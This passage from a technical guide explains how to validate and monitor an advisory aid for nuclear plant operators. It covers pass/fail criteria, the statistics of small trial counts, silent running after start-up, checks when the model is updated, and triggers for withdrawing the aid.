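| Outcome | The crew cuts the feed before the automatic shutdown acts | Pass/fail |
| Time | The crew does so within 30 minutes of the pump failure | Pass/fail |
| Reliance | The crew rejects advice to carry on after the pump fails | Pass/fail |
| Awareness | The crew can say whether cooling water is flowing | Diagnostic |
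| Workload | Ratings are no higher than without the aid | Diagnostic |

If the time limit is not set before the test, a team that sees a crew take 32 minutes can easily persuade itself that 35 would have been safe. The limit should also leave a margin, because performance may vary more in a real plant than in the test.

Using several measures guards against misleading results from any one of them. Watkins and colleagues also compared automation that waited for approval with automation that acted unless the participant objected. Automation that acted without waiting produced faster responses, but some measures indicated a higher workload. In a separate analysis of simulator data, NRC researchers found that students and operators rated their workload lower than physiological measurements suggested. A good questionnaire score should therefore not outweigh a slow response.

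A pilot test with people who will not take part in the main test can reveal faults in the equipment or the instructions. But fixing one fault can create another. During the formaldehyde experiments, Amazu and colleagues changed the emergency shutdown button to blue after a participant pressed it by mistake. The new colour led to the later mix-up with the close button. The NRC wants companies to retest each correction, generally with the method that found the original problem.

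### What a small number of trials proves

Suppose eight crews face the failed pump and all eight respond correctly. If the true probability of failure is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
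|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Eight successes are therefore compatible with crews that fail almost one time in three. To show a failure rate below 10%, which the usual credit for an operator's response assumes, the company needs 29 trials without a failure. It needs 46 trials if one fails and 61 if two fail. The NRC asks companies to document the statistical basis for their conclusions, but its method does not specify how many crews to test.

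A test of 29 trials can also reject a good design. If crews fail 5% of the time, they have only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. The company may then be tempted to make a minor adjustment and run the test again. A design with a true failure rate of 10% has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 13% chance of passing at least one of three. The company should report every attempt and decide in advance how many trials it will add if a crew fails.

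The calculation assumes that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. If eight crews each complete four scenarios, the 32 results are not independent, because a crew that has misunderstood the aid may fail all four. In the extreme case, where each crew either always succeeds or always fails, the 32 results provide no more information than eight, and the limit is again 31%.

Partial similarity can be estimated with a correction. If m results come from each crew and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of trials is roughly

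n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, the 32 results are equivalent to about 17 independent trials, and the limit is about 16%. The company should also calculate a separate limit for each scenario that matters, because a crew's success with four easy faults provides little evidence about how it would handle wrong advice.

A plant with five shift crews cannot provide 29 independent crews. It could recruit crews from similar plants, or get more information from each trial by analysing response times. Suppose eight crews respond in an average of 12 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3 minutes. If response times are normally distributed, the company can be 95% confident that at least 90% of crews would respond within about 20 minutes, well inside the 30-minute limit.

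This is much stronger than the result from counting successes, but it depends on the shape of the curve. Most crews may take about 12 minutes, while an occasional crew settles on the wrong diagnosis and never responds. Eight trials could easily include no such crew. If the plant cannot collect enough evidence about how crews respond to a hazard, it should rely on an automatic safeguard and treat the operator's response as extra protection.

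### Checks after start-up

A simulator test leaves out some pressures of real work. One of the NRC's examples is conflict between production and safety, as when the shift manager at the fictional reactor refused a shutdown because of a late order. The company therefore has to keep checking after the aid enters service.

Testing can begin with silent running, in which the model processes live data and records its output, while operators continue to use the old system and do not see that output. This gives a realistic count of false warnings. It also makes the warnings easier to judge, because operators cannot have acted on them.

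Engineers learn little about rare dangers from silent running. If the cooling pump fails once in ten years, a three-month trial has only about a 2.5% chance of including a failure. Engineers still have to test detection with simulated faults and records of past ones. Silent running also doesn't show how operators will use the advice.

The next step is to show the aid to operators while the old displays remain available. The NRC notes that this gives staff a backup while they learn the new system, but it can clutter the control room and show two different values for the same reading. Members of one crew may prefer different displays, which makes teamwork harder. If the new screen is present but not yet in use, it needs a clear label so that nobody relies on it.

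Once the aid is in full use, the company should track these readings for each type of fault and each operating state:

- how often operators accept or override its advice, and how often the advice was right
- how long they take to respond, including the slowest tenth of responses
- how many alarms and warnings each console receives in ten minutes
- how crews perform in unannounced drills.

If operators go from accepting 85% of the system's advice to accepting 99% within six months, the advice may have improved or they may have stopped checking it. A simulator drill that includes wrong advice can show which of these happened. The company can tell crews that some training sessions will include wrong advice without saying which ones. It should not put false readings on the screens of a running plant, where an operator might act on them or overlook a real fault.

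The NRC wants plants to have a monitoring programme that detects declining performance before it compromises safety, with closer attention to the most important actions. It does not expect them to repeat the full validation periodically. Where real accidents are too rare to provide data, simulator training can supply the closest available evidence.

After updating a model, engineers should also replay the same recorded cases through the old and new versions and examine every case that got worse. Suppose the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 930. The new version may have corrected 70 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Those 40 are especially dangerous because operators have learned to trust the aid in those cases.

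If an update doesn't change the aid's advice or warning times, this replay may be enough. If it changes what operators see, how urgently they must act or where the aid makes mistakes, crews should test the aid in the simulator again. Similarly, the NRC says minor plant modifications with little effect on workload or errors may not need a new validation.

### When to withdraw the aid

The company should also decide before start-up which readings will lead it to withdraw the aid. NUREG-0711 gives no such values, and they depend on the hazard. For the slower reactor, a company could start with these:

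| Reading | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | An essential sensor fails, or the plant enters a state the model was not tested in | Remove the affected advice immediately |
| Dangerous error | The aid misses a danger it was designed to detect, or an operator follows wrong advice toward one | Withdraw the aid until an investigation is complete |
| False warnings | 20 or more in a week, when silent running averaged ten | Return to silent running |
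| Drills | Crews follow wrong advice in three of ten drills | Withdraw the aid and retrain or redesign |
| Response time | Responses to real alarms become slower than before the aid | Withdraw the aid unless another cause is clear |
| Alarm load | The aid's warnings push a console above ten alarms in ten minutes | Stop its less urgent warnings |

The trigger for false warnings allows for ordinary variation. If false warnings occur independently at an average of ten a week, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 290. A drifting sensor can cause such clusters more often, but a drifting sensor is also a good reason to stop showing the warnings. The drill trigger is less certain, because crews that follow wrong advice only 10% of the time would still reach it in 7% of sets of ten drills. That rate is acceptable because withdrawing a sound aid for a few weeks usually does less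 harm than keeping a dangerous one.

An unusually low or high override rate should not be a trigger on its own, but it should prompt a review of individual cases.

Withdrawing the aid is also a change that operators have to handle. If the aid fails during an upset, the screen should mark its advice as unusable and keep the underlying readings visible. For less urgent problems, the company should wait until the plant is running steadily before withdrawing the aid, and tell every shift what has changed. Crews should practise working without the aid before they have to.

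The company also has to check whether its safety calculations depended on the aid. On the 12-minute reactor, the operator might have had enough time to respond only because of an early warning. If so, the company must provide another safeguard when it withdraws the aid, or stop the reactor until it can.
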